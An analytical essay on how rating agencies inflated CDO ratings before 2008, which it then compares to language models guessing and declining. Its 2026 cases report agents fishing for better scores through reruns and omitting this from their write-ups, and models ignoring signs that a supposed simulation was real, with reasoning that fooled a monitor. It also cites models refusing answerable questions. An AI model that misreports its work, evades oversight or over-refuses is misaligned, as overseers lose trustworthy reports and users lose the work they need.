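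S&P left out the last row of the schedule. When the fund adopts a better version, or discovers that an old test was wrong, it still owns the bonds it bought on the old advice. Suppose it holds 120 such bonds and the new version would reject 18. Some of those rejections come from ordinary variation between runs, so the fund first reruns the old version on the same files. If the old version now rejects 7 of the 120 bonds, about 11 of the 18 rejections reflect a real difference between the versions. The fund can't tell which 11, so someone has to read all 18 files, and it should not be the trader who approved the purchases.

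## Why the agencies stayed confident: fees, market share or honest belief

S&P's managers had commercial reasons for leaving old ratings alone, but they may also have thought the ratings were sound. More generally, the agencies may have inflated ratings to keep the banks that paid them, or their analysts, like most people in the mortgage business, may have sincerely believed that house prices would not fall nationwide. Banks can also get inflated ratings from honest agencies by asking several and using the most favorable rating.

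The reason for the agencies' confidence matters because a remedy for one cause may not address another. Keeping analysts away from the sales staff helps if the analysts are under pressure, but not if they are honestly mistaken.

### Pressure to keep the issuers

Issuers save money when an agency requires less credit support. In a $430 million mortgage pool, two extra percentage points of support turn $8.6 million of Aaa securities into lower-rated ones. If investors want one percentage point more interest on those, the extra support costs $86,000 a year. An issuer who disliked an agency's preliminary answer could pay a small fee, drop the agency and keep the answer secret.

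*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) recounts how former Moody's managers described this to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Gary Witt testified that underwriters readily threatened to drop an agency to get their way on any point. Eric Kolchinsky, who had run the team for US ABS CDOs, said he had been able to refuse only one deal. The banker on that deal brought in another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

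Emails released by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations show staff discussing rating methods and lost business together. In August 2004, S&P employees planned to discuss changing the criteria for CDOs of real estate assets "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals". The writer of the March 2005 email about the mortgage model's known errors also said the new version could have come out months earlier if staff hadn't had to "massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share". In October 2007, with mass downgrades under way, a Moody's employee asked whether a fall in the company's share of CDO deals, from over 98% to 94%, was a reason for concern.

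The emails show that the pressure to win deals was real and that some people objected to it, but not how often it changed a rating. Investigators chose them from a very large collection, and some point the other way. In June 2005, an S&P employee warned that "screwing with criteria" to win a deal put the whole business at risk. Another wrote in July 2007 that neither greed nor a lack of ethics would bring S&P down, and that "it will be arrogance".

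The refused budgets are also ambiguous evidence of motive. Raiter told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that management gave no reasons for denying him the money to build a model on 2.8 million loans. He also said market share "was not a problem" for his group, which by 2004 was rating 92% to 96% of deals. In his view, executives had grown complacent because they credited their own skill for profits that came from low interest rates and from regulators who favored a few agencies. If he is right, managers may have refused to pay for better data because the business was doing well without it. But a group with a 95% share can still fear losing it, and the March 2005 email suggests some staff did.

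### What S&P and Moody's acknowledged

In 2015, the Justice Department announced that S&P had agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle lawsuits by the federal government, 19 states and the District of Columbia. S&P also signed a statement of facts, which is better evidence than the emails because the company agreed to the wording.

The Justice Department's statement describes how S&P updated its rating software, CDO Evaluator, in 2004 and 2005. The head of the global CDO group set commercial goals for the new version: it should have little effect on CDOs with junk-rated assets, and it should improve the results of investment-grade deals by two to three notches so that S&P could win more synthetic CDOs. He resisted changes that a senior analyst proposed because he expected S&P to lose business over them. In July 2005, after an investment bank complained that S&P would lose its advantage on lower-rated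 pools, a managing director reported that the company had "toned down and slowed down" the launch.

The statement also covers the months before the mass downgrades, when S&P's surveillance group was reporting serious trouble in subprime pools.

| Date | What happened at S&P |
|---|---|
| November 14, 2006 | The head of mortgage surveillance circulates a spreadsheet called "Subprime_Trouble.XLS". In more than half of the 2006 subprime deals, severely delinquent loans equal at least 25% of the protection below the lowest-rated class. |
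| January 11, 2007 | Her group's minutes record a deflating "Housing Bubble" and trouble for ratings of A and below in 80% of deals. |
| February 7 | The group recommends public warnings on tranches from about 30 deals and an internal watch on about 20 more. |
| February 12 | A committee that includes staff who rate new deals approves warnings on 18 tranches from 11 deals. |
| June 11 | The group reports re-running all 18,000 subprime ratings since 1996. On average, severe delinquencies exceed the entire protection below the tranches rated BBB or lower. |
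| July 10 | S&P issues public warnings on 612 classes of subprime securities. |

From February 7 to July 10, S&P kept rating CDOs made up largely of subprime securities. It did not adjust its criteria, even though its analysts' reports pointed to many downgrades.

The statement is less definite about why the company held back. The head of mortgage surveillance wrote on February 12 that she was "fine with where we are", but several colleagues said she regularly complained that executives were stopping her downgrades to protect the business. Another manager said he had been told that the executive in charge of structured finance had decided on only "incremental downgrades". S&P agreed that these people gave these accounts, but not necessarily that the accounts were true. Justice Department officials said that S&P had let the pursuit of profits bias its ratings, but Zarroli, a radio reporter,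 noted that S&P did not admit wrongdoing in the statement.

Moody's settled in 2017 for nearly $864 million, according to the Justice Department. The company stated at the top of its announcement that the agreement "contains no finding of any violation of law" (Moody's, 2017). But it acknowledged that it had secretly loosened its Aaa standard for CDOs.

Moody's published a limit on the expected loss for each grade. In March 2004, an internal memo warned that the company might be unable to compete in synthetic CDOs with its existing Aaa limit. The next month, a committee let analysts use the geometric mean of the Aaa limit and the limit for Aa1, the next grade down. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. If the Aa1 limit is ten times the Aaa limit, the acceptable expected loss on $1 million over five years would rise from $16 to about $51. In May 2006, the committee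 also allowed the ordinary average, which would be $88 in this example.

According to the committee's minutes, Moody's would make no formal announcement. Many arrangers knew about the looser limit, according to the Justice Department's statement of facts, but Moody's never told the general market. It stopped using the limit in November 2008, again without telling investors.

The minutes also contain an honest argument for the change. The committee thought the Aaa limit was "extraordinarily conservative" compared with the limits for other grades and with the default record of corporate bonds, and it called the limit a "serious business issue". If the technical argument was good, Moody's could have published it along with the new limit. But the committee rejected a revised table and kept the old one in print while analysts used a looser limit. Moody's staff also knew that the difference mattered,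 and in May 2007 they began to allow for it when rating CDOs made of other CDOs' Aaa tranches.

The change was too small to explain the collapse. When Moody's removed the looser limit from its software in 2010, it described the effect as about half a notch, while the average downgrade in 2008 was 5.6 notches. Its new correlations may have mattered more. In Moody's own tests on two CDOs of mortgage securities, they lowered expected losses and therefore the credit support required. In February 2005, CDO managers wrote by email that this change had apparently made Moody's more competitive, although it still required more support than S&P.

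### Adjustments beyond the model

Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, looked for signs of pressure in the ratings. They obtained data on 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007 from one agency, which their later work with Nickerson identifies as S&P. For each CDO, they compared the share of the deal that qualified as AAA under the agency's main credit model with the share that the agency actually rated AAA.

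On average, the model supported a AAA rating for 63.4% of a deal, and the agency gave AAA to 75.5%. Griffin and Tang call the difference an adjustment, and it was upward in 84% of the CDOs. It was largest, at 26.8 points, in the fifth of deals with the lowest model results, where the model supported 42.6%, and it was almost zero in the fifth with the highest. As a result, deals with very different assets had AAA tranches of similar size.

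A rating committee can have good reasons to depart from a model, such as an experienced CDO manager, insurance on the senior tranche or a cash reserve. Griffin and Tang found that these reasons explained very little of the adjustments. They also found that the agency later downgraded CDOs with larger adjustments more. A ten-point larger adjustment was associated with 21% to 38% higher odds of a more severe downgrade, depending on the controls. If the committee had known something useful that the model left out, these CDOs should have done better than the model implied.

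The agency also departed from its own default standards. Griffin and Tang (2012) report that 91.2% of AAA-rated CDOs before April 2007 met only the agency's standard for AA. Once both departures are counted, the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for BBB.

Griffin and Tang acknowledge that some unmeasured feature of the deals could in principle account for the adjustments. Their figures also show that the adjustments cannot explain why CDOs of mortgage securities did so much worse than other CDOs.

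| Main assets of the CDO | Average adjustment to the AAA share (points) | AAA tranches downgraded by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate loans | 16.0 | 30.0% |
| Tranches of other CDOs | 14.7 | 63.0% |
| Bonds | 10.4 | 24.0% |
| Asset-backed securities, mostly mortgages | 8.1 | 78.6% |

CDOs of mortgage securities received the smallest adjustments and had the most downgrades. The main error in their ratings was in the default probabilities and correlations used in the model, not in the committee's adjustments.

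Commercial interest could have influenced those inputs as well. In *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two departments of the same agency that had different financial incentives. The department that rated new deals used more favorable assumptions than the surveillance department for the same CDOs. Changes in the CDOs' assets between the two reports did not explain the gap, and the CDOs with the more favorable assumptions were more likely to be downgraded later. A mistaken belief shared across the company would be a poor explanation for this result.

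### The case for honest belief

*Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) rejects the popular story that insiders knowingly sold bad mortgages to outsiders. It argues that borrowers, lenders and investors all expected house prices to keep rising, and that their decisions made sense given that belief. A lender has little reason to check a borrower's income if the house will soon be worth more than the loan.

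The best evidence for honest belief is who lost money. If bankers had known that the securities were bad, they would have sold them all. Instead, firms in the mortgage business took heavy losses, as Citigroup did on its ABS CDOs, and those losses nearly brought down the financial system in 2008. The biggest winners included the hedge fund managers John Paulson and Michael Burry, who had little or no previous experience with mortgage investments.

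Foote and colleagues also examined the claim that lenders trapped borrowers with low introductory payments. If this had caused the crisis, borrowers would have fallen behind after their payments rose. Of the borrowers who lost their homes between 2007 and 2010, only 12% owed a higher monthly payment when they first fell behind than when they took out the loan, and 84% owed the same. This also weakens the common view that most defaults came from borrowers who could not refinance before their introductory rates ran out.

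The agencies may have honestly believed in their ratings even if analysts understood the risk of falling house prices. *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Lehnert, Gerardi and colleagues, 2008) concludes that analysts understood what a fall would do to subprime loans but thought it unlikely. For example, a 2005 report by Lehman Brothers analysts estimated losses on subprime deals under five scenarios, according to the blog post *Conditional Insight, Unconditional Disaster*. The estimated losses were between 1% and 6% in the three more favorable scenarios, 11.1% if house prices stayed flat for the next few years, and 17.1% if prices fell by 5% a year.

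Suppose one analyst gives falling prices a 5% chance and flat prices a 15% chance, and expects an average loss of 4% otherwise. The expected loss is 5.7%. Another analyst accepts the same loss estimates but puts the chances at 30% and 40%, and gets 10.8%. The two could use identical loan models and data and still disagree by a factor of almost two, because data from years of rising prices can't establish how likely a national fall is.

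Honest belief explains the agencies' confidence in the AAA tranches of subprime pools well. These tranches lost nothing until pool losses reached about 23%, so they would have survived even Lehman's worst scenario, and most did survive the crash. They would have seemed safe even to someone quite worried about house prices.

The account explains the ratings of ABS CDOs less well, as Foote and colleagues partly concede when they note that AAA tranches of CDOs did much worse. Losses of 17% would have wiped out the BBB tranches of most subprime pools, and with them any CDO built from those tranches. S&P's limit for a AAA rating on the ten-year CPDO was a default probability of 0.728%. By that limit, an analyst could honestly rate such a CDO AAA only if they thought the chance of a serious national fall in prices was below about one in 137 over ten years. An analyst who thought a fall unlikely,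 but put the chance at 5%, could not have justified the rating.

Some analysts may have been that confident. A more likely explanation is that nobody had to compare the two numbers, because the CDO and mortgage groups worked separately, and so it's possible that nobody held the belief that justified the rating.

Insiders' losses are also better evidence of what bankers believed than of what raters believed, because banks held the securities and agencies only published opinions on them. Even at a bank, the trader who bought a CDO might have collected a bonus years before it failed.

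### Inflated ratings from honest raters

Even agencies that are right on average can produce inflated ratings if issuers choose between them. Suppose two agencies estimate how much of a deal can be AAA, and each makes random errors with a standard deviation of s. The issuer uses the larger estimate. For any two numbers A and B,

larger of A and B = (A + B)/2 + |A − B|/2

On average, the first term equals the truth, so the bias is half the average gap between the agencies. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the gap A − B has a standard deviation of √2 × s, and its average size is 0.80 times that. The bias is therefore

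½ × 0.80 × 1.41 × s ≈ 0.56 s

For a familiar kind of deal, with s at 2 points, the published AAA share is about 1.1 points too high. For a new kind, with s at 10 points, it is 5.6 points too high. Greater uncertainty is enough to increase the bias, and new products are the most uncertain. Griffin and colleagues cite a formal model of this "rating shopping" by the economists Skreta and Veldkamp, and note that theorists expect it most in complex and opaque markets like the one for CDOs.

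The same arithmetic applies to anyone who picks the best of several test results. Suppose the fund tests five vendors' trading agents on 40 recent cases each, and all five have a true accuracy of 90%. Each score has a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. The best of five independent scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations too high, so the winner will score above 95% on average. With 300 cases each, the overstatement shrinks to about 2 points. The fund can remove it by testing the winner again on new cases.

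Rating shopping works only if the issuer can drop the stricter agency, and CDO issuers often could not. Griffin and colleagues find that 84.7% of the AAA CDO capital rated by Moody's or S&P was rated by both. An issuer who needs AAA from both agencies has to size the tranche to the smaller estimate, which makes the average bias −0.56 s, on the cautious side. If the issuer can choose any two of three agencies, the middle estimate determines the size, and the average bias is zero.

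Moody's and S&P also agreed more often than two independent raters should have. In the 716 CDOs for which Griffin and colleagues had both agencies' inputs, the agencies' default probabilities for the same deal differed by 30.3% on average and their correlations by 57.2%, enough to change the size of the AAA tranche by 10.5% under a common model. Yet among tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, both gave AAA to 96.3% of the capital.

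Griffin and colleagues argue that the stricter agency gave way, which they call catering. When Moody's model allowed an AAA tranche 10% larger than S&P's did, S&P raised its result by about 7%. In the opposite case, Moody's raised its result by about 3.5%. The agencies did not discuss deals with each other, but a banker could tell one what the other had said. Catering is a form of the pressure described above.

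S&P's adjustments predicted downgrades. If S&P had made them because it took its rival's view as honest evidence about the assets, they should have made its ratings more accurate. The agency that originally judged a deal's assets riskier also eventually tended to downgrade the deal further, so its original judgment had been informative.

The evidence on whether tranches with a single rating performed worse is mixed. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches with only one rating, especially from S&P, were more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008. This fits rating shopping, since an issuer who shows one rating may be hiding a worse one. Griffin and colleagues found the opposite in a larger set of 2,790 CDOs, where AAA tranches rated by both S&P and Moody's defaulted more often than those rated by only one. The Griffin result deserves more weight because Benmelech and Dlugosz's data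 end before many of the downgrades.

### What staff knew, and when

If the raters were sincere, their internal records should show the same confidence as their published ratings. Before 2006, their records on house prices largely do. Neither settlement describes an employee who, in 2004 or 2005, predicted a national fall in prices and was overruled. Staff did know of narrower errors at the time, such as those in the lower grades of subprime pools and in Moody's unpublished Aaa limit.

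By early 2007, S&P's surveillance group was writing about a housing bubble while the company still rated new CDOs on old assumptions. In a December 2006 email, an S&P employee had hoped to be "wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters". One sarcastic email proves little, but the surveillance reports went to senior executives. Honest belief is therefore a reasonable defense for many ratings from 2004 to early 2006 and a poor one for CDO ratings from February 2007 onward. Most of the subprime pools that later failed already had ratings by then, so even an honest response in 2007 would have come too late for them.

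### Raters whom someone else paid

If fees were the problem, agencies that investors pay should have done better. Studies that Griffin and colleagues cite suggest they did in corporate bonds. Cornaggia and Cornaggia found issuer-paid ratings less accurate and slower to change, and Bruno, Cornaggia and Cornaggia found that ratings from Egan-Jones, which investors pay, were superior. Becker and Milbourn found that competition from Fitch lowered the quality of Moody's and S&P's corporate ratings, as pressure for market share would.

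These studies cover an area where every agency has decades of defaults to learn from, so they can't show that an investor-paid agency would have recognized the risks of an ABS CDO. Investors also had reasons to want high grades, because AAA assets required less capital, so a bank that paid for a rating might also have shopped for a favorable one. The comparison between S&P's departments is more relevant, since both were looking at the same CDOs.

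### Where the data were thinnest

Misrating was worst in ABS CDOs, for which the agencies had the least evidence. All three accounts predict this, so the overall pattern does not distinguish between them. Honest mistakes last longer where few defaults contradict them, selection produces more bias where estimates vary more, and pressure works best where nobody can prove an analyst wrong.

The direction of the errors is more informative, because raters who are merely uncertain should err on both sides. Of 916 adjustments, 84% were upward. The goals for CDO Evaluator, Moody's Aaa limit and the volatility that ABN Amro urged on S&P also leaned toward leniency. But Moody's analysts made their subprime model stricter than its data implied, and Griffin and Tang found that S&P's default standards for CDO tranches rated BBB and below were tougher than its published ones. Still, most of the money was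 in AAA tranches, where the errors mostly favored issuers.

Most likely, the causes worked together. Analysts had so little data that they could defend a wide range of numbers, and commercial pressure pushed them toward the lenient end. An analyst could honestly choose a correlation of 0.3 over 0.5 because no evidence ruled it out. This would explain why the emails contain so few admissions of dishonesty even though the errors were so one-sided.

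### What each account implies for a remedy

The remedy for commercial pressure is to separate the people who rate from the people who sell. Moody's settlement requires this separation, independent review of changes to rating methods, and pay for certain staff that does not depend on the company's financial results. The chief executive must also certify compliance, yearly or at other regular intervals, for at least five years.

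S&P's code of September 2004, which it described as a restatement of existing policies, barred fees from affecting ratings. Yet the head of the CDO group had already set market-share goals for the rating model that year, and in July 2005 S&P slowed the model's launch after a bank complained. In November 2005, S&P barred employees from mentioning a client's business to influence an analyst. At Moody's, managers received targets for both market share and the quality of ratings, and one wrote in 2007 that the company mostly left them to resolve the "dilemma". Restricting what employees can say to analysts does little to protect ratings if the same manager is responsible for both targets.

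If mistaken beliefs were the cause, these reforms would have changed little. Foote and colleagues argue that lenders who expect prices to rise will willingly keep a share of their own loans, so requiring this would not prevent a bubble. They recommend making the housing finance system strong enough to withstand large price swings. An agency could apply the same idea to a single rating by publishing the fall in house prices at which the security would start to lose money. Analysts could estimate that fall fairly well, and investors could then judge how likely it was.

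The remedy for selection is to disclose every agency the issuer approached, as the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the crisis, calls for. An investor who knew that three agencies had looked at a deal and only one had published could discount the rating. But disclosure fails if the strict agency raises its rating to keep the deal, because then there is no rejected rating to disclose.

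Griffin and colleagues propose that agencies publish their main assumptions, data, methods and fees, as well as any departure from the model. This would help whichever account is right. An investor who saw that the model supported 63% of a deal as AAA and the committee had approved 75% could ask why, without knowing whether the committee was greedy or sincere. Disclosure would not have exposed errors that all the models shared. It might help arrangers design deals around the model, but they already had free access to the agencies' software.

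## Why language models and agents answer when they should not

The rating agencies' analysts had little data, and the banks whose securities they rated paid the fees. A language model earns no fee, but it often answers questions that its data can't settle instead of saying "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. Learning from text produces some errors even without any incentive, and most of the tests that developers use to compare models reward guessing.

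### Errors that need no incentive

A developer first trains a model to predict a very large collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage leads to errors even if every statement in the collection is true. Their argument compares writing true statements with sorting true statements from false ones. Anyone can use a model as a sorter by counting a statement as true when the model gives it a high enough probability. If that sorting goes wrong, so does the writing:

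share of false statements written ≥ about 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly

The bound leaves out small corrections and assumes a test set that is half true and half false. Sorting true from false is hardest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because the number of facts that appear once indicates how many are missing altogether. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, "if you know", it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

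These errors are the counterpart of the rating agencies' honest mistakes. They aren't inevitable, since a program that answered only from a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. In post-training, the later stage of training, developers could teach a model to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues think the tests that developers try to score well on discourage this.

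### What a scoring rule rewards

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks. Nine marked each answer right or wrong and gave nothing for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, allowed partial credit, but an honest refusal could still score below an answer rated fair that contained invented facts.

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 of 100 questions. One declines the other 30, while the second guesses and gets six of them right. The second model ranks higher, with a score of 76 to 70, despite giving 24 wrong answers.

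To change this, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, then

expected score of answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering raises the expected score only when p, the probability that the answer is correct, is greater than the threshold t. At t = 0.9, the penalty for a wrong answer is 9, so a guess with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3. With no penalty, the same guess has an expected score of 0.6. The table also gives the total scores of the two imaginary models.

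| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Value of a 60% guess | Model that guesses | Model that declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 76 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 52 | 70 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 4 | 70 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −140 | 70 |

(The paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

A user can set the confidence threshold for answering at L/(G + L), where G is the gain from a right answer and L is the loss from a wrong one. For example, a corporate bond might pay one percentage point a year more than a safe bond and lose 60 points in a default. Buying it for a year makes sense only if its chance of surviving is above 60/61, or 98.4%. A test that only counts right answers gives the same score to a buyer who is 60% sure and one who is 99% sure, if both turn out to be right.

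Several national exams have subtracted marks for wrong answers and told the candidates so. Kalai and colleagues want AI benchmarks to do the same, because a single model could then score best at every threshold by declining to answer whenever its chance of being right is below that threshold. This works only if the model's confidence is accurate. A model that is 95% confident on questions it gets right only 70% of the time will answer at a threshold of t = 0.9 and lose 2 points per question on average.

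The paper supports its claim about grading with a proof and a survey of benchmarks. It does not test experimentally whether models decline more often when the grading changes. Three of its four authors work at OpenAI, and they place much of the responsibility on benchmarks that outsiders built. A developer can still penalize wrong answers in its own training, however public benchmarks score them.

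### Questions about things newer than the model

*AbstentionBench*, a 2025 benchmark, covers six kinds of unanswerable question, including those with missing information, those with false premises and those about matters of opinion, according to *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026). Only one of the six, questions whose answers have changed since training, resembles the problem of a new security.

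*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested models on 300 questions about features of the video game Minecraft that its wiki first described after March 31, 2025, and 700 questions that older wiki pages could answer. Models that could search had only the older pages. One question concerned copper horse armor, a new item that gives 4 points of protection. Gemma 4 31B replied that the pages did not contain the answer. Llama 3.3 70B, without search, answered 8 points. Qwen3 32B answered 0 because, it claimed, the item did not exist.

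Thakur and colleagues count a refusal as correct only if the model admits it lacks the knowledge. They tested 27 models, 13 of them both with and without a reasoning mode, and averaged the results.

| Access to older pages | Correct refusals on unanswerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One search | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| One search, then up to two more if the model judges the pages insufficient | 46.4% | 69.3% |

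The first search helped a great deal, but the extra searches added almost no accuracy and made models less likely to decline when they lacked the answer. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined a question about a new creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after searching further, it answered using a passage about Magma Cubes. S&P's CDO analysts similarly gave mortgage bonds the correlation they used for companies.

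More reasoning did not help either. Without search, the reasoning mode lowered correct refusals in 8 of the 13 models, by 14 points on average, and raised them significantly in none. Models more often denied that the item existed instead of admitting uncertainty. With search, the effect varied by model. The result without search depends on counting these denials as failures, which is the right choice for a fund. If a trader asks about a type of bond that first appeared in March 2026, an agent might reply that no such bond exists and assess the nearest familiar one instead. The trader would then have an assessment of the wrong instrument.

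Larger models were more accurate, but neither larger nor newer models were better at admitting ignorance. These results come from a single game, and 20 of the 27 models were open-weight, so the results may not hold for the strongest models in other fields. The instructions also didn't mention that the game might have items newer than the models' training data. A fund could easily add such a warning, but Thakur and colleagues did not test whether it works.

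### Models that decline at very different rates

Recent commercial models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight of them multiple-choice questions on Arctic science with an option to abstain. When the correct answer was among the choices, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of questions. The Gemini models abstained on about 6%, the Claude models on 36% to 48%, and ChatGPT Astra on 63%.

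The researchers then replaced the correct answer with another wrong one. Abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average, though a model that could tell the correct answer was missing would have abstained much more often. The increase was statistically significant for just two of the eight models. Abstention rates therefore depended far more on the model than on whether a correct answer was available.

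Agents did better at recognizing missing evidence in *EarthRecord* (2026), which asked them to use tools to answer questions about land changes in satellite images. The evidence could not settle 12 of the questions, and each model attempted these three times. Ten models declined to answer in at least 30 of their 36 runs, while Kimi K2.5 declined in 20 and Gemini 3 Flash in only 5.

Some of the cautious models also declined questions they could have answered. The next table covers 41 questions that required the agent to recognize something and to use a map, again with three attempts at each. The counts are calculated from the paper's percentages, and the last four columns apply the scoring rule to them.

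| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, no penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 88 | 25 | 10 | 88 | 63 | 13 | −137 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61 | 5 | 57 | 61 | 56 | 46 | 16 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 1 | 72 | 50 | 49 | 47 | 41 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, GPT-6 Sol scores highest by a wide margin. At a penalty of 3 it comes last, and at 9 it scores far below a model that declines every question. No single ranking suits all users, so a fund that picks an agent by its rank on an accuracy leaderboard has accepted a confidence threshold of zero, probably without realizing it.

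Oh and colleagues suggest that an agent's stated confidence becomes inflated during longer tasks, as its record of the task fills up with tool results and messages, some of them unreliable. In their customer service tests, Kimi-K2.5's stated confidence on retail tasks predicted success barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.523, while GPT-4.1's on telecom tasks reached 0.685. Lin and colleagues note that averaging over all stages of a run can hide overconfidence that appears only late, when an agent is most likely to be placing an order.

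### Two cases from 2026

Agents can also overstate what they have found. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a better way of training a model. The benchmark for success was a recently published human method that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

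Both agents reran almost identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score, and neither write-up made this clear. A score picked this way is usually too high, as is the best of several vendors' test scores. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some measures. GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Both agents also described their methods in detail without explaining that the methods contributed little and drew on existing work.

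Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue. They were misleading because of what they omitted, as was a AAA rating issued without disclosing how little data it was based on. Owen and Bye don't claim to know whether the cause was cheating, confusion or incoherence. A similar question about the rating agencies remains unsettled.

In the other case, a model has evidence that its situation differs from the description it was given. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines security exercises in which Anthropic told models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to real systems. Anthropic concluded that the models tended to disregard or misread signs that the setting was real, in ways that favored continuing the task.

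Anthropic showed other copies of the most seriously affected model the same evidence that model had seen in the exercise, one piece at a time and without the history of the exercise. According to Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, the copies judged 79% of the items to be signs of a real system, while the model had treated 1% of them that way in its reasoning during the exercise.

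Griffin and Tang similarly compared two S&P departments' assumptions about the same CDOs. A fund can use this method by giving a second copy of its agent the tool results but not the proposed trade, then comparing the two copies' readings.

Models' explanations are poor evidence of why they acted. In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents to the models' belief that the setting was simulated, because the models' written reasoning referred to a simulation. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. The reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which accepted that the environment was simulated and would have missed the worst incident.

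### How far the comparison with fees holds

The comparison with rating agencies applies better to developers than to models. A developer that trains its model to decline questions will drop on leaderboards that count only right answers, much as an agency that demanded more credit support lost deals. Firms that sell agents have a similar reason to discourage declining, since customers will pay less for an agent that often hands work back.

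However, a fund that buys an agent usually pays for its answers and suffers from its mistakes, whereas issuers paid for ratings and investors bore the losses. The fund therefore has good reason to want accurate answers, and it can switch to another vendor. This protection weakens when mistakes take years to show, as they can with bonds, or when someone else bears the losses. A fund manager who earns a fixed fee on clients' money may care more about getting quick answers than the clients would.

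The pressure on a model also works differently. A banker could threaten to take a deal elsewhere, and an analyst could give in or refuse. Training shapes a model's behavior before anyone asks the question, so there is no direct equivalent to separating analysts from salespeople, and any correction has to come through training, testing or the software around the model. Users can still shop for an answer by asking again. If an agent declines a question 60% of the time and each attempt is independent, a trader who asks five times has a 92% chance of getting at least one answer. The fund can limit this by recording every attempt and treating the first refusal as the result.

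The evidence is also too mixed for test scores to explain everything. ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63% of the Arctic questions, so benchmarks do not force developers to produce models that guess. Developers face the same leaderboards, yet even models from one company went from almost never declining to declining most of the time. In the security cases, Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its training records, but they did not become more common during training, which suggests that training did not directly reward them. Additional alignment training reduced the bias in a separate test.

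Kalai and colleagues are probably right that accuracy-only scoring favors guessing. The measurements suggest that a developer can choose to resist this pressure, which makes declining partly a product decision, as a rating agency's criteria were.

### What users lose when a model declines

Developers can fairly reply that refusals have drawbacks too. *EarthRecord* found that GPT-6 Astra declined 25 recognition questions on all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of them correctly every time. The cautious models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, typically made two or three tool calls before declining a recognition question, mostly without looking at an image, compared with five to ten calls when they answered. Many of their refusals therefore reflected too little effort rather than missing evidence.

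Training a model to decline unanswerable questions can also make it decline answerable ones. Thakur and colleagues tested three models trained this way. One, Trust-Align 3B, correctly declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for the model it was built from, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Other models without this training had similar pairs of rates, so the training had made the model more reluctant to answer without making it much better at recognizing which questions to decline.

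The effect is worse when new cases are rare. If the fund's agent behaved like Trust-Align 3B and 5 of every 100 questions were unanswerable, it would decline about 58 of the 100, about 54 of them unnecessarily. If a trader needs 20 minutes to work through each declined question, the unnecessary refusals would take about 18 hours. After doing 54 ordinary cases by hand, the trader is unlikely to treat the next refusal as a warning.

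## Declining to answer and telling users what is new

If an agent refuses too often, its users learn to ignore refusals, but if it never refuses, they can't tell which cases need attention. When an arranger brings a rating agency a new kind of instrument, the agency can likewise rate it, rate it with a warning, or turn it down. Before the crisis, almost no rules governed that choice, but regulators have since written some.

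### The rules for rating something new

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), an association of national market regulators, published a voluntary code for rating agencies in 2004 and tightened it in May 2008. IOSCO's *The Role of Credit Rating Agencies in Structured Finance Markets* (2008) explains that many investors had "effectively outsourced" their own analysis of mortgage securities to the agencies, whose models may have been faulty or out of date.

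Under IOSCO's current *Code of Conduct Fundamentals for Credit Rating Agencies* (2015), experienced senior managers should review whether their agency can feasibly rate a type of debt that is materially different from what it already rates. If there is little historical data, the agency should disclose this and explain how it may limit the rating. If a security's complexity or a lack of robust data raises "serious questions" about whether the agency can produce a good rating, the agency should not issue one. An agency may depart from the code if it explains how its own approach achieves the same aims.

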